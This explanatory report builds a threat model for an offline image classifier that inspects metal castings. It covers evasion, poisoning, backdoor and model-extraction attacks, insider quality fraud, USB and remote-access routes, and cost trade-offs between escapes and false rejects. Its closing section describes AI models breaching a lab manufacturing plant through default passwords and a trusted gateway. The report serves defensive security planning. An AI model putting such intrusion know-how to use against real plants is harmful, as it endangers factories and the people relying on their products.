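# Threat Modelling for an Offline Image Classifier in Factory Inspection

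## What does a factory image classifier do, and what does its threat model contain?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a few categories. In factory inspection, the picture shows a part that has just come off a machine, and the categories are usually good and defective. Human inspectors still do much of this work, but they are slow, get tired, and disagree. Many factories have therefore moved the job to neural networks, programs that learn from example images to tell good parts from defective ones. The network often runs on a computer beside the line, and its output determines whether the part goes on to the customer or into a reject bin.

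A defective part that passes inspection is an escape, and a good part that is rejected is a false reject. Both happen by accident every day, but an attacker may also want to cause them. A threat model is a written statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do, together with the assumptions about the system that limit the attacker. Defenders need one because nobody can test every attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports more than 11,354 references on attacks against machine learning between 2021 and July 2024. Many of those attacks need something that an attacker at a particular production line may not have, such as a copy of the model.

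### An example line

This example uses an imaginary foundry and illustrative round numbers. The line produces metal castings, which are parts formed when liquid metal sets in a mould. Their usual surface defects are cracks, blowholes, porosity and sand holes. *SLGA-YOLO*, a paper on a detector for castings, notes that these defects can shorten a part's service life and endanger machines and users. Thirty castings a minute pass the camera, or 14,400 in an eight-hour shift. Two percent of them, 288, are defective.

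Two rates describe how well the classifier does. Recall is the number of defective parts it rejects divided by all defective parts. The false reject rate is the number of good parts it rejects divided by all good parts. The example classifier has a recall of 98% and a false reject rate of 1%, which gives this shift:

| | Rejected | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective castings | 282 | 6 | 288 |
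| Good castings | 141 | 13,971 | 14,112 |
| All castings | 423 | 13,977 | 14,400 |

A third of the castings in the reject bin are good. Overall accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is about 99%, but a program that passed every casting would be right 98% of the time. Escapes and false rejects need separate counts because an attacker could switch off defect detection and let 288 bad castings through while lowering accuracy by only one percentage point.

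The example's false reject rate is probably optimistic. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (Krishnaraj and Chopade, 2026) describes a Bosch station for fuel-injector needles, now in series production, that rejected 10.9% of good needles in its evaluation. At that rate the foundry would throw out more than 1,500 good castings a shift. The Bosch station also caught all 104 defective needles, but this is only weak evidence that it detects a larger share of defects than the example's 98%, because a classifier that missed 2% of defects would still catch all 104 about one time in eight.

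### One casting's trip through the station

The classifier is one component of the inspection station, which also includes the part holder, lights, lens, camera, computer, reject mechanism and records. A wrong verdict can start in any of these components.

The **holder** first positions the casting where the camera can photograph it. The inspection line for small electrical switches in *Automated Defect Detection for Mass-Produced Electronic Components* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses mechanical equipment including pneumatic clamps, push rods and solenoid valves, and its cameras cover all six sides. The Bosch fixture turns each needle through 18 positions, and two cameras photograph it at each one, for 36 frames per part. At this stage, the only data are control signals, such as "part present" and the position count. The physical things that can be changed are the casting's surface,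 including any dirt or coating on it, and the way it lies. A single camera misses a crack on the underside if the casting isn't rotated.

The light and lens produce no data, but their brightness, colour, timing and focus settings affect the verdict. *Engineering Framework for Intelligent Vision Inspection Systems (EF-IVIS)* (Rysiński and Jancarczyk, 2026) reports an experiment that kept the camera geometry fixed and switched between white, red, green and blue light. Detection and classification results changed with the colour. Milder disturbances did less harm in a laboratory station tested in *Integration of Machine Vision and PLC-Based Control for Scalable Quality Inspection* (Maślanka, Jancarczyk and Rysinski, 2025). The tests varied the room light by 20% either way and put a little dust on the lens cover. Accuracy stayed above 93%, with 2–3% more false alarms when the light fluctuated.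 These results suggest that such a system can tolerate a dusty workshop, but they are much weaker evidence that it can withstand someone deliberately choosing the worst possible light.

**Camera.** A programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that runs the moving parts, triggers the camera. The resulting image, 1280 by 1024 pixels in the Bosch case, goes by cable to the inspection computer, or stays inside the camera if it has its own processor. Someone with the right access could alter the exposure, the trigger timing or the image in transit.

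**Preprocessing.** Software then crops, masks, resizes and rescales the picture. The Bosch station shrinks its shaft images to 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves about one pixel for every 26 in the original. This does little harm there, because the shaft model looks for bent needles, but the same step could erase a hairline crack. In one of the studies that Rysiński and Jancarczyk draw on, engineers drew a mask by hand so that the software analysed only the relevant edge of a machined surface, and the classification improved. A misplaced mask would make classification worse, and moving the mask only takes a change to a setting in a file.

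**Score, threshold and rules.** The model computes a score from the prepared image using its parameters, which are millions of learned numbers stored in a file on disk. The station calls the part defective if the score exceeds an operating threshold. Often the station also applies plain rules. The Bosch software discards any detection with a confidence below 0.50, then applies ten rules from the company's quality standards. For example, the rules allow a mark of up to 28 by 28 pixels in most of the needle's lower seat region, but more than five tolerable marks in one frame count against the part.

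These rules have a large effect on the verdict. When Krishnaraj and Chopade let any detection reject a needle, the station rejected 159 of 276 good needles. With the rules applied to the same model outputs, it rejected 30. An attacker who changed the few numbers in these rules could just as easily let more defective needles through, and a check of the model file would not detect the change. The rules also make the verdict depend on the hardware. The Bosch team converted millimetres to pixels with a calibration target at a fixed working distance, so if the camera is later a little farther away, the same scratch covers fewer pixels and may fall below the limit.

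The verdict reaches the PLC as a very small message, in the simplest case a single bit. The PLC can then apply its own logic before acting. Maślanka and colleagues programmed theirs to take a majority vote over three consecutive inspection results, which cut the false alarm rate from 7.5% to 5.4%. They also let the operator change tolerances or switch the part type from a screen on the line, so the final decision depends on settings outside the model.

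**Reject gate.** *Automated inspection station rejects defects*, a trade article by Vision Systems Design, describes a wheel that carries each part past a camera, then to a reject mechanism that can remove it, and then to a stop where any remaining part drops into the good-part bin. This layout has two weaknesses. First, the PLC has to match each verdict to the right part, so a slip of one position throws out a good part and keeps a bad one. Second, parts pass by default, so a part ends up in the good-part bin if a valve fails, a wire is cut or a message is lost. If the line instead rejected every part unless it received a "good" signal, these faults would cause many false rejects, which somebody would soon notice.

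**Record.** The station may store the image, score, verdict and time. The Bosch system logs the types of defect it found and a representative frame, and the PLC in the switch line keeps a second count of parts. An investigator would consult these records after a complaint, so an attacker could benefit from deleting or editing them even though this changes no verdict.

Stored images are often used to retrain the model. *Dual-Mode Deep Anomaly Detection for Medical Manufacturing* (Zanon Diaz, Siogkas and Corcoran, 2025) proposes a system that detects gradual changes in the images. When it finds one, people review the images and decide whether the product has changed or the model needs retraining. This makes the data path a loop, so an image captured today, and the label someone gives it, can affect the decisions of a model deployed months later.

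### Learning from defects, or only from good parts

Inspection classifiers learn in two ways, and the difference affects what an attacker could corrupt. A supervised defect classifier trains on labelled examples of defects, usually alongside good parts. An anomaly detector trains only on good parts and flags whatever departs from them. *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues, 2026) uses both on Philips shaver housings. An anomaly detector trained on 50 good housings decides whether something is wrong, and a supervised classifier then names the defect. The researchers had so few pictures of real defects that they generated synthetic ones.

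The main argument for anomaly detectors is that a well-run line makes few bad parts to train on. Hönel and Nordqvist (2025) also argue in *From Lab to Factory*, based on their work on forged metal parts, that it is often impossible to list every conceivable defect in advance. They found, however, that most anomaly detection methods work badly with the poor images and unfavourable conditions of real factories. *ISP-AD* (2025), which presents a large dataset from real industrial inspection, reports that adding labelled defects to the training data improved detection by large margins.

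The choice also determines how engineers can set the threshold. With good parts only, Zanon Diaz and colleagues take the average score of the good parts and add two standard deviations:

threshold = mean of good scores + 2 × standard deviation of good scores

They estimate that about 97.7% of good parts score below that threshold, so it is set to reject the other 2.3% falsely, about 325 castings a shift in the foundry. When they have labelled defects, they instead choose the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. Accuracy treats an escaped defect and a false reject as equally bad, which few factories would agree with. Sapoutzoglou and colleagues stress that a false reject wastes a good product, while an escape may send a defect further down the line.

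Each kind depends on an unchecked assumption that matters for the threat model. A supervised classifier needs correct labels, and an anomaly detector needs every training picture to show a good part. The detector's threshold may also be set using the same pictures.

### What "offline" means

*A reconfigurable smart camera implementation for jet flames characterization* (2026) defines on-device AI as models that run directly on local hardware instead of relying on cloud systems. Factories have practical reasons to want this. Stropeni, Genilotti and colleagues (2026) name strict real-time and privacy requirements in *Efficient Visual Anomaly Detection at the Edge*. At thirty castings a minute, the foundry has two seconds for each part, and a slow network could use up that time.

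"Offline" is a stricter term than "edge", the industry's word for computing near the machine. The system in *EdgeMLOps* (2025) runs its model at the edge but sends the results to a cloud platform. An offline station, in the ordinary sense, has no internet connection and classifies images without a cloud service. It may still exchange data with other machines in the building, and parts, people and updates reach it.

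The usual map for those connections is the Purdue model, which sorts a factory's equipment into layers from the physical process up to the business offices. The lower layers are operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, uses these levels. The right-hand column places the foundry's equipment on them:

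| Purdue level | What belongs there | In the foundry |
|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors and actuators | Camera, lights, part sensor, reject gate |
| 1, local controllers | PLCs and similar devices | The PLC that moves the gate |
| 2, local supervision | Operator screens and line-control software | Inspection computer and its screen |
| 3, site-wide supervision | Production-management systems, process-data archives | Production records, image archive |
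| 4 and 5, enterprise | Business and corporate networks | Office computers, quality reports |

A smart camera like the one Maślanka and colleagues used does not fit the map neatly, because it combines the image sensor and the model in one housing and so belongs partly at level 0 and partly higher up. The map is still useful because, at each crossing between levels, a defender can ask which cable, account or memory stick carries data across, and in which direction.

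### Goals, knowledge and capabilities

NIST's guide (AI 100-2) provides the terms for describing the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues classify the attacker's goals by the kind of damage. An integrity violation makes the system give wrong answers that suit the attacker, such as a pass for a cracked casting. An availability breakdown stops others from getting timely, reliable service, as when the station hangs or rejects so many castings that the foundry switches it off. A privacy compromise leaks restricted information, which here includes both the model and its training images.

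Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows it fully, including the model's architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its internals and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. A gray-box attacker falls in between and might know the type of network but not its parameters. Few people near a foundry would start with white-box knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers study that case mainly to test a system against the worst possible adversary.

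The guide lists six attacker capabilities. Four are control over the training data, the model, the source code, and the "testing data", meaning the inputs that the finished model receives. At an inspection station, anybody who can scratch, oil or turn a casting has some control over the testing data. The fifth, query access, is the ability to submit inputs and get answers back. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction on the attacker, who cannot choose the labels on the training images.

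The list comes from machine learning, so a factory has to translate it into who has access to what. A practical way to do this is to ask who can reach the parts, the station hardware, the operator's screen, the computer's maintenance account, the supply of data and models, or the device and copies of its disk.

Four attacks come up again and again in the literature:

- **Evasion** changes what the classifier receives at inspection time so that it gives a wrong verdict. The model itself stays as it was.
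- **Poisoning** corrupts the training images or labels, so that the trained model makes errors.
- A **backdoor** is hidden behaviour in a model that a chosen visual pattern, the trigger, sets off. The attacker usually needs access twice, once to plant the behaviour and again to show the trigger to the camera.
- **Model extraction** obtains a working copy of the model, either from its answers or from the hardware that runs it. It spoils no castings by itself, but a copy is a good place to rehearse an evasion attack.

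Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave conventional attacks on the computers around a model out of this vocabulary and assign them to ordinary cybersecurity, but these attacks matter a great deal for an offline station. Somebody who raises the operating threshold or cuts the wire to the reject gate can get a bad casting shipped without attacking the machine learning. A threat model for the station therefore has to cover both conventional attacks and attacks on the machine learning.

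### Attack or fault?

The guide also excludes flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. CISA similarly lists the manipulation of AI data and models separately from model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as production moves away from what the training data covered. An attack differs from a fault in being intentional, but an image doesn't show intent. Oil smeared on the lens produces the same picture whether someone left it there by accident or on purpose.

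The foundry also can't tell an accidental smear from a deliberate one by counting escapes. It averages about six a shift, but if each defective casting independently has a 2% chance of slipping through, about one shift in fifteen will have ten or more by chance alone. Nobody knows the count on the day anyway, because the station has just passed those castings as good. The distinction matters most for the repair, because cleaning the lens fixes an accidental smear, but a person who smeared it on purpose can come back the next night or tamper with the lights instead.

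## Who gains from a wrong verdict, and which error do they want?

Someone who smears the lens on purpose expects to gain from it. If the foundry can work out what that gain might be, it knows which wrong verdicts to look for and how long an attack would have to run before the attacker benefited. Most of the likely attackers want bad parts to pass. Some want good parts rejected, and a few don't care about the verdict.

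### What there is to gain

The attacker's obvious goal is an escape, such as a cracked casting that the customer accepts and pays for. The opposite goal is a false reject. A few hundred false rejects waste stock, and a few thousand may force the foundry to stop the line. In the threat model of *ConfGuard* (2026), a paper on AI agents that make maintenance decisions, the attacker likewise wants the agent either to neglect a failing machine or to replace a healthy one. The paper's defence passes suspicious cases to a human, so an attacker who can't change any decision may still send people so many cases that the agent stops doing useful work. A foundry that sets doubtful castings aside for a person to check has the same weakness.

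Some stations also grade or measure the defects they find, so an attacker might want a wrong grade or size. *Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing* (2026) covers both aims, among others. Size matters wherever the rules allow small marks. The Bosch station allows marks of up to 28 by 28 pixels on part of the needle, so a needle with a 30-pixel-wide mark there would pass if the software measured the mark as 27 pixels wide, even though the model had found the defect. An error in the other direction could send repairable castings to scrap.

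A false record is a separate goal, because a record can be false even when every verdict is right, or when nobody inspected anything. BioSpace reports that some analysts at a Pennsylvania laboratory of the testing company Eurofins recorded their counts of microorganisms only in certain circumstances. They could leave results out without interfering with a test.

The remaining goal is to steal the model or the product knowledge in its images. A few months of stored pictures would show a competitor what the part looks like from every inspected side, which defects the process tends to produce, and how often. Theft causes no wrong verdicts, so the foundry might never find out.

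### Who would want it, and for how long

The table matches these goals to the people who might have them. It is based mostly on reasoning about incentives, because only the second row is supported by a long public record.

| Who | What they would want | How long it must go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier with a bad batch | Escapes, but only among its own parts | Until the customer has paid, or longer if the customer can trace failures back |
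| Worker or manager under quota | Escapes, milder defect grades, clean records | As long as they stay in the job, perhaps years |
| Saboteur | Whichever error hurts more | Minutes or hours for false rejects; for escapes, until the parts have shipped |
| Extortionist | A stopped line | Only until the line stops, after which the victim has to know |
| Competitor | The model and images, or escapes that damage a rival's name | Indefinitely for theft; for escapes, until customers have the parts |
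| State | Product knowledge, or failures in particular equipment | Possibly years |

The first row applies to the foundry in two ways. The foundry buys materials from suppliers who may want to get a bad batch past it, and it supplies customers who may run their own inspection stations.

Extortionists do attack manufacturers, but one who can lock the inspection computer has no need to fool the classifier that runs on it. *The Risks to Manufacturing from AI-Driven Cyberattacks*, a web page by the security company HALOCK, lists two ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand money. One forced the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro into manual operation in 2019, and the other disrupted plants of the meat company JBS around the world in 2021.

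An attacker who does need time has to trade damage against secrecy. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) argues that attackers who corrupt training data may gain nothing if the defender notices, because the defender may throw the whole training set away. The paper therefore models an attacker who tries to do as much damage as possible while keeping the risk of detection low. It studies models that predict numbers instead of sorting images, but the same trade-off applies to an image classifier. Making the foundry's station pass everything produces 288 escapes in a shift, but it also leaves the reject bin empty, which the shift leader will probably see before lunch. If the station misses only one kind of crack, the attacker gets fewer escapes a day, but perhaps for months.

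### How people have defeated quality control

The evidence about workers and managers under quota comes from investigations that companies ran themselves or commissioned from outsiders. An outside committee confirmed 844 cases of quality misconduct at Nidec, a Japanese maker of electric motors (Nidec, 2026). The oldest cases go back to 2012, according to AP's *Motor Maker Nidec Finds Hundreds of Cases of Quality Control Misconduct* (2026).

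In most of these cases, 805 in all, staff changed the people, machines, materials or methods behind a product without the notice or approval that the customer's contract required. Only 22 cases, under 3% of the total, involved falsified or invented test and inspection results, but all 22 were among the 60 that the committee classed as significant, making up more than a third of that group. The count is also a poor measure of how often people did these things, because the committee merged similar conduct at one site into a single case, even across different products and customers.

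Two of the committee's examples resemble what could happen at an inspection station. In Nidec's small-motor division, a process couldn't consistently meet customers' specifications. Staff relaxed the internal pass criteria without asking the customers, and sent them results that differed from the measured values. When the responsible departments recognised the problem, they wrote internal rules that permitted such changes under certain conditions. At another business unit, Nidec Instruments, staff skipped inspections and entered standard values that met the specification, as if they had measured them.

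The committee concluded that in most cases people did this without direct personal gain, under pressure from targets, costs and deadlines. About 90,000 employees answered its questionnaire, and 31.9% of them named such internal pressure as a cause.

The method was simpler at Toray Hybrid Cord, which makes reinforcing cords for tyres and hoses. When a result missed the limit in a customer's contract, somebody overwrote it with one that met the limit. Nussey and Yamazaki (2017), in *Japan Inc scandals widen as Toray admits cheating*, report that two quality control managers led this and that there were 149 false results over eight years, or about one every three weeks. Changes that rare would be very hard to see in any average. The company had checked 40,000 entries (European Rubber Journal, 2017) and described the size of the changes as insignificant. Outside experts blamed a shortage of staff,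 worn measuring equipment, delivery dates and managers with no interest in quality control (The Japan Times, 2017).

Nussey and Yamazaki put the combined revenue from the 149 cases at only $1.35 million. But according to European Rubber Journal (2018), the car-parts maker Toyoda Gosei found that fibres with falsified test data had gone into some of its brake hoses, although it saw no immediate problem.

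Daihatsu, Toyota's small-car subsidiary, cheated in certification tests, which support a new model's application for official approval. This is a different activity from inspecting parts on a line, but the methods are instructive. Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023) counts 174 irregularities, across 64 models and three engines. Daihatsu's third-party committee, in *調査報告書（概要版）* (2023), sorted the 174 by method:

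- 143 were false entries in test documents. In a pedestrian-protection test, for instance, the impact speed was higher than the rules allow. The extra speed made the test harder to pass, and the car had passed. The tester still wrote down a lower speed, to avoid having to explain the real one to the examiners.
- 28 were rigged cars or equipment. Testers set off side airbags with a timer, because engineers had not yet developed the control unit that was supposed to detect the crash.
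- Three were manipulations of raw data. In a 1998 crash test held in front of an official examiner, a tester had data from a rehearsal ready in advance, swapped them in on the measuring system afterwards, and handed the examiner the output.

The last example is the closest to an attack on a camera station. The examiner watched one crash and received head-acceleration readings from another.

The committee described the people involved as ordinary employees cornered by an extremely tight development schedule. With very few exceptions, it found no involvement above group leader. The oldest case dated from 1989. Employees used the company's internal reporting line 1,968 times between 2011 and mid-2023, but apart from some suggestions that touched on the causes, none of those reports pointed to the cheating, which came to light after somebody reported it to an outside body.

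In all three cases, the people involved wanted products to pass and deadlines to hold, and they mostly seem to have believed that the products were good enough. They were insiders, and those who faked results generally did not need to defeat a measuring instrument, because they could change the limit, the sample or the reported number. The misconduct went on for a very long time. It ended largely because people talked, through a staff survey at Toray, interviews and self-checks at Nidec, and the whistleblower at Daihatsu.

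The published accounts show that people are willing to defeat quality control, but they are much weaker evidence about attacks on classifiers. None describes anyone fooling an image classifier, so they don't show whether the same people could or would attack a model. They also don't give a rate, because they cover only companies that got caught, and an investigation into a company's own staff isn't designed to find a hostile supplier or a foreign intelligence service.

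A classifier that writes its own records may reduce the temptation to falsify results, since nobody types in the numbers, but the station still has a pass limit. Nidec's small-motor staff relaxed their criteria when the process couldn't meet them, and somebody under the same pressure at the foundry could raise the operating threshold on the inspection computer. The insider who wants escapes looks like the most credible attacker in the table.

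### Has anyone attacked an inspection classifier?

A limited search of the web and research papers found no confirmed attack on a factory inspection model. This is only mild evidence that such attacks are rare, because the search did not cover news archives and a manufacturer that shipped bad parts because of one would have little reason to announce it.

The cases people have collected come from other fields. *Case Studies Page*, an early and now outdated list from the US research organisation MITRE, has 11 entries, none about factory inspection. Most concern online services, translation, and filters for malware or email. The nearest is an attack on a face recognition system in which the attackers hijacked the camera feed.

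In June 2026, the French research institute CEA-List (2026) described a backdoor in an AI system that uses vibrations and guided waves to look for damage in structures. The institute calls it the first experimental demonstration of its kind. It shows that researchers who control the training can plant such a backdoor, but not whether anyone outside a laboratory has tried.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critical review of evasion research, suggests that real attackers use cruder methods than academic ones. It cites a study of a working phishing-website detector that found small traces of inputs meant to deceive the model, none of which used an existing attack from the research literature. The review also cites surveys in which practitioners were often unaware of these attacks or unconcerned by them, so some attacks may have gone unrecognised. At the foundry, a first attacker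 would probably try oil, bad lighting or a changed setting well before a mathematically optimised pattern.

### What each error costs

The two kinds of error differ greatly in price. Suppose that an escape costs the foundry €2,000 on average, for the customer's claim, the replacement and the work of sorting through other castings from the same day. Suppose that a false reject costs €20, for the energy and labour that went into a casting the foundry will now melt down. Both figures are assumptions, and the average for escapes hides a wide spread, because most bad castings do little harm and a few could do a great deal. The errors then cost, per shift:

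cost = escapes × €2,000 + false rejects × €20

One attack raises the share of defective castings that the station misses from 2% to 50%, while another raises the share of good castings that it rejects from 1% to 20%.

| | Normal shift | Half the defects missed | A fifth of good castings rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escapes | 6 | 144 | 6 |
| False rejects | 141 | 141 | 2,822 |
| Cost of escapes | €12,000 | €288,000 | €12,000 |
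| Cost of false rejects | €2,820 | €2,820 | €56,440 |
| Castings in the reject bin | 423 | 285 | 3,104 |
| Overall accuracy | 99.0% | 98.0% | 80.4% |

The first attack causes about a twentieth as many wrong verdicts as the second, but five times the damage. Based on these figures, the foundry should worry about escapes first.

The ranking depends on the assumptions. The second attack produces 19.6 false rejects for each escape the first produces, so the first attack costs more only if an escape costs more than about 20 times as much as a false reject. Here it costs 100 times as much. The ranking would reverse if a false reject cost more than about €102 instead of €20, which is plausible for a large, already machined casting, or if an escape cost less than about €390, as it might when the only defects are cosmetic.

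Which attack does more damage also depends on the defect rate, because an attacker can only let through defects that exist, and a very good process produces few. With the original costs, the two attacks do equal damage when about 0.4% of castings are defective, or 57 a shift instead of 288. Below that rate, rejecting good castings does more damage.

A stopped line can also reverse the order. If the foundry halts production for an eight-hour shift because it no longer trusts the station, the loss exceeds €288,000 if each hour of lost production costs more than €36,000.

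These costs are per shift, so the total depends on how many shifts pass before somebody intervenes. An attack that causes false rejects would send 388 castings an hour to the reject bin, up from about 53. If the crew reacts within an hour, the attack has wasted about €7,000 worth of good castings. Escapes leave the factory, and if the first complaint arrives after ten shifts, they have cost €2.9 million. A careful defender could catch them sooner because the reject bin would hold a third fewer castings than usual, but only if somebody counts them and the attacker hasn't added good castings to the bin to keep the number steady.

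A patient saboteur might therefore choose a milder attack. Raising false rejects from 1% to 5% adds about €11,300 to the cost of a shift, and the crew may well blame the model, since the Bosch station's false reject rate was about twice as high with no attacker involved. This attack would take about 24 shifts to do as much damage as the escape attack does in one. But false rejects can also lead to escapes. A crew that keeps finding sound castings in the bin will be tempted to raise the operating threshold or bypass the station, and then defective castings get through without further help from the attacker.

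### Measuring whether an attack worked

Research on classifiers often reports how much an attack lowers accuracy. At the foundry, this would rank the two attacks in the wrong order of harm, because there are 49 good castings for every defective one and accuracy mostly reflects how the good ones are classified. Missing half of all defects lowers accuracy by one percentage point, while rejecting a fifth of good castings lowers it by almost 19, even though the first attack costs the foundry five times as much.

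For an attacker who wants escapes, the measure of success is the escape rate, the share of defective castings that pass. It should be measured at a fixed false reject rate, because a station that rejected every casting would have no escapes but would be useless. *StyleAT* (2026) takes this approach to a similar problem in face recognition. It assumes that the system's owner has already set the threshold to keep false positives below a target such as 1%, then looks mainly at how many false negatives the attacker can cause. In the foundry, a tester would keep the threshold at its production setting, with 1% false rejects, and count how many more defective castings pass under attack.

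The attack's success rate should include only castings that the station rejects when nobody interferes. If a tester has 50 defective castings and the station normally catches 49, an attack that gets 25 of those 49 through has succeeded 51% of the time. The tester leaves out the 50th casting because the classifier misses it even without an attack.

Even the escape rate can mislead if the tester averages it over all defective castings when the attacker cares about only some of them. A supplier or night-shift manager might need 40 particular cracked castings to pass, out of the 288 defective ones in a shift. If all 40 get through, the attacker has succeeded completely, yet the station still catches 84% of the shift's defects and its accuracy falls by less than a third of a percentage point. Only a count restricted to those 40 castings would reveal the attack's success.

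## What does being offline rule out, and what does it leave open?

Keeping the inspection station offline prevents an attacker from testing altered images on the model remotely. If the foundry's model ran as a public web service, a supplier who needed 40 cracked castings to pass could open an account under a false name, upload thousands of altered pictures and keep the ones the model scored as good. With an offline station, every attempt needs a real casting in front of the camera or a file loaded onto the inspection computer, so the attacker has to be on site or know someone who is.

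Being offline prevents an attacker from downloading the model from the station over the internet, or from remotely raising the operating threshold overnight and restoring it before the day shift arrives. Without a live connection, an attacker also can't watch the results and adjust the attack, so they have to plan everything beforehand and may never find out whether it worked.

An attack planned in advance can still succeed without a connection. A program installed in March can raise the threshold in June, and a setting changed by hand stays changed.

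The threats that remain also depend largely on whether the offline station shares a factory network with internet-connected machines or has no network cable at all.

| | On the factory network | On no network |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger sends pictures to the model | Only after breaking into another machine first | Ruled out |
| Someone far away copies the model from the station | Only after breaking into another machine first | Ruled out |
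| Someone far away changes a setting during a shift | Only after breaking into another machine first | Ruled out |
| A planted program acts at a set time | Possible | Possible |
| Someone on site copies the model or changes a setting | Possible | Possible |

Being offline therefore protects most against extortionists, competitors and states that have nobody near the production line, but very little against an insider who wants defective parts to pass inspection.

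Being offline also protects only the copy of the model at the station. The integrator, the company that designed and installed the station, may have trained the model on its office computers and kept a copy there with the training images. A thief could take that copy through the office's internet connection. CISA and its partner agencies advise owners to find out where their training data is stored, keep it under their own control, and learn how vendors get access to it, especially from abroad or through a cloud service.

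### The routes that remain

An offline computer still needs new software, which someone has to bring in on a USB drive or laptop. The fewer network connections a station has, the more it depends on these devices.

The industrial company Honeywell reported in 2025 that a quarter of the incidents its response team handled involved someone plugging in a USB device, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware and USB attacks are hammering OT systems*. Some of the malicious programs were more than ten years old and still worked, partly because factories keep equipment for decades and rarely update it. Honeywell sells a product that scans USB drives, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Its figure covers only incidents that reached its own team, and does not show how often drives cause trouble or that the drive was the cause each time.

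Honeywell's scanners give a rough idea of how often drives carry something harmful. They checked more than 31 million files and blocked nearly 5,000 threats, or about one in every 6,200 files. Most factories would eventually handle 6,200 files. The most prominent threat, a program called Ramnit, steals passwords and was first used for banking fraud, so it would not make the foundry's classifier pass cracked castings. But if a drive can bring in Ramnit by accident, an attacker could also use one to bring in an altered settings file.

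NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (SP 1334, 2025) recommends physical and technical controls on who can use portable drives and how. At the foundry, this could mean a locked cover over the USB ports, two numbered drives that never leave the building, and a separate computer that scans every file before it reaches the station.

A service technician's laptop may have been on the internet that morning and in another customer's factory the day before. The technician often plugs it into the inspection computer or the PLC, bypassing any firewall that protects them, and logs in with full rights.

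**Remote access.** An integrator may prefer to fix a fault from its own office, through a connection that the factory opens for the repair. The station is online while that connection is open. A small mobile-network router in the PLC cabinet can keep the station online for years without the IT department knowing.

The best survey evidence on outside access comes from *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), a report from the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. Of 330 respondents, 22% had a security incident in their industrial systems within a year. Half of those incidents involved unauthorised access by an outsider and 38% involved ransomware. Respondents could choose several types, so the two groups overlap.

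Only about 73 organisations had an incident, so even if the sample were random, the figure of one half could be off by 11 percentage points either way. The security company Acronis sponsored the survey, and manufacturing was not among its four most common industries. Christopher treats the outsider incidents as a problem of remote access, but respondents ticked an answer that didn't specify how the outsider got in. The survey gives no separate incident rate for offline equipment, so 22% is not the yearly risk for a station like the foundry's.

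Among the survey's respondents, 31% had no formal central list of their remote access points, or no list at all. Those organisations cannot reliably tell whether a given machine is offline. Christopher, in *The SANS 2025 State of ICS Security Report*, traces much of the problem to 2020, when companies hurriedly opened remote connections because of the pandemic and then left them in place. The report recommends sending every session through one guarded computer, known as a jump host, recording each session, and having somebody approve any privileged action. At most 13% of respondents had fully introduced session recording or live approval.

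A model or software update comes from a trusted company and is installed by someone with administrator rights, so it passes most of the barriers that would stop a stranger. An attacker who tampers with the update before delivery doesn't need to visit the foundry.

The foundry's station sends its counts to a production database at level 3 of the Purdue model. If the station also reads the part number from that database to choose the right tolerances, anyone who can edit that entry can make the station apply the rules for a less demanding part. The attacker can do this without logging in to the inspection computer or changing its files.

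CISA recommends designs that push data out of the factory network without giving anyone outside standing access into it. Where data has to reach the business network, CISA favours one-way transfer and a staging area with audited contents. The foundry could send out its counts this way, but it would still need another way to bring in part numbers, such as having an operator scan a barcode.

**Image archives.** Engineers copy stored pictures out of the factory to retrain the model. A thief could copy the pictures or the model onto a portable drive without using a network. One uncompressed greyscale picture of 1280 by 1024 pixels takes about 1.3 megabytes, so with one picture per casting the foundry produces about 19 gigabytes a shift. A pocket-sized one-terabyte drive would hold 53 shifts of pictures. The model is much smaller, since ten million parameters at four bytes each take 40 megabytes.

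AI has made it easier to exploit a large archive of unsorted pictures. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*, reports that Chinese and North Korean hackers already use AI platforms to analyse stolen information. The archive is also used to retrain the station's model, so someone who altered it outside the factory could change the model's verdicts.

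### How much skill an attacker needs

Threat models often assume that attackers lack skill. Breaking into a factory used to take days or weeks of work and require expertise in both office networks and PLCs. Several tests in 2026 suggest that factories can no longer rely much on attackers lacking skill.

The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton had AI models attack a laboratory copy of a manufacturing plant, with hundreds of devices, real controllers and a robotic arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models achieved all eight objectives. In one run, a model was acting inside the control zone just over 16 minutes after breaching the outer defences. For comparison, just under half of the incidents in the SANS survey were detected within a day.

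The models mostly used default passwords and the equipment's own protocols. A skilled engineer could have done the same, but the models were faster and more persistent. One model altered the wrong version of an operator's screen, detected that the display had not changed, then found the right version and took over the display. It also found a single gateway with live, logged-in connections to 14 devices, including every PLC it had identified. The foundry's database link carries a similar risk, because an attacker who takes over a machine that the station already trusts may not need the station's password.

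Booz Allen's findings, published on 6 October, are preliminary, and people had to approve each exploit and each action with a physical effect, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). The tests therefore do not show how often an unsupervised model would break something or be detected. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* adds that Booz Allen did not name the models, that it chose the objectives and the environment itself, and that others still need to replicate the work. The firm also sells security services for industrial systems, as its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* shows.

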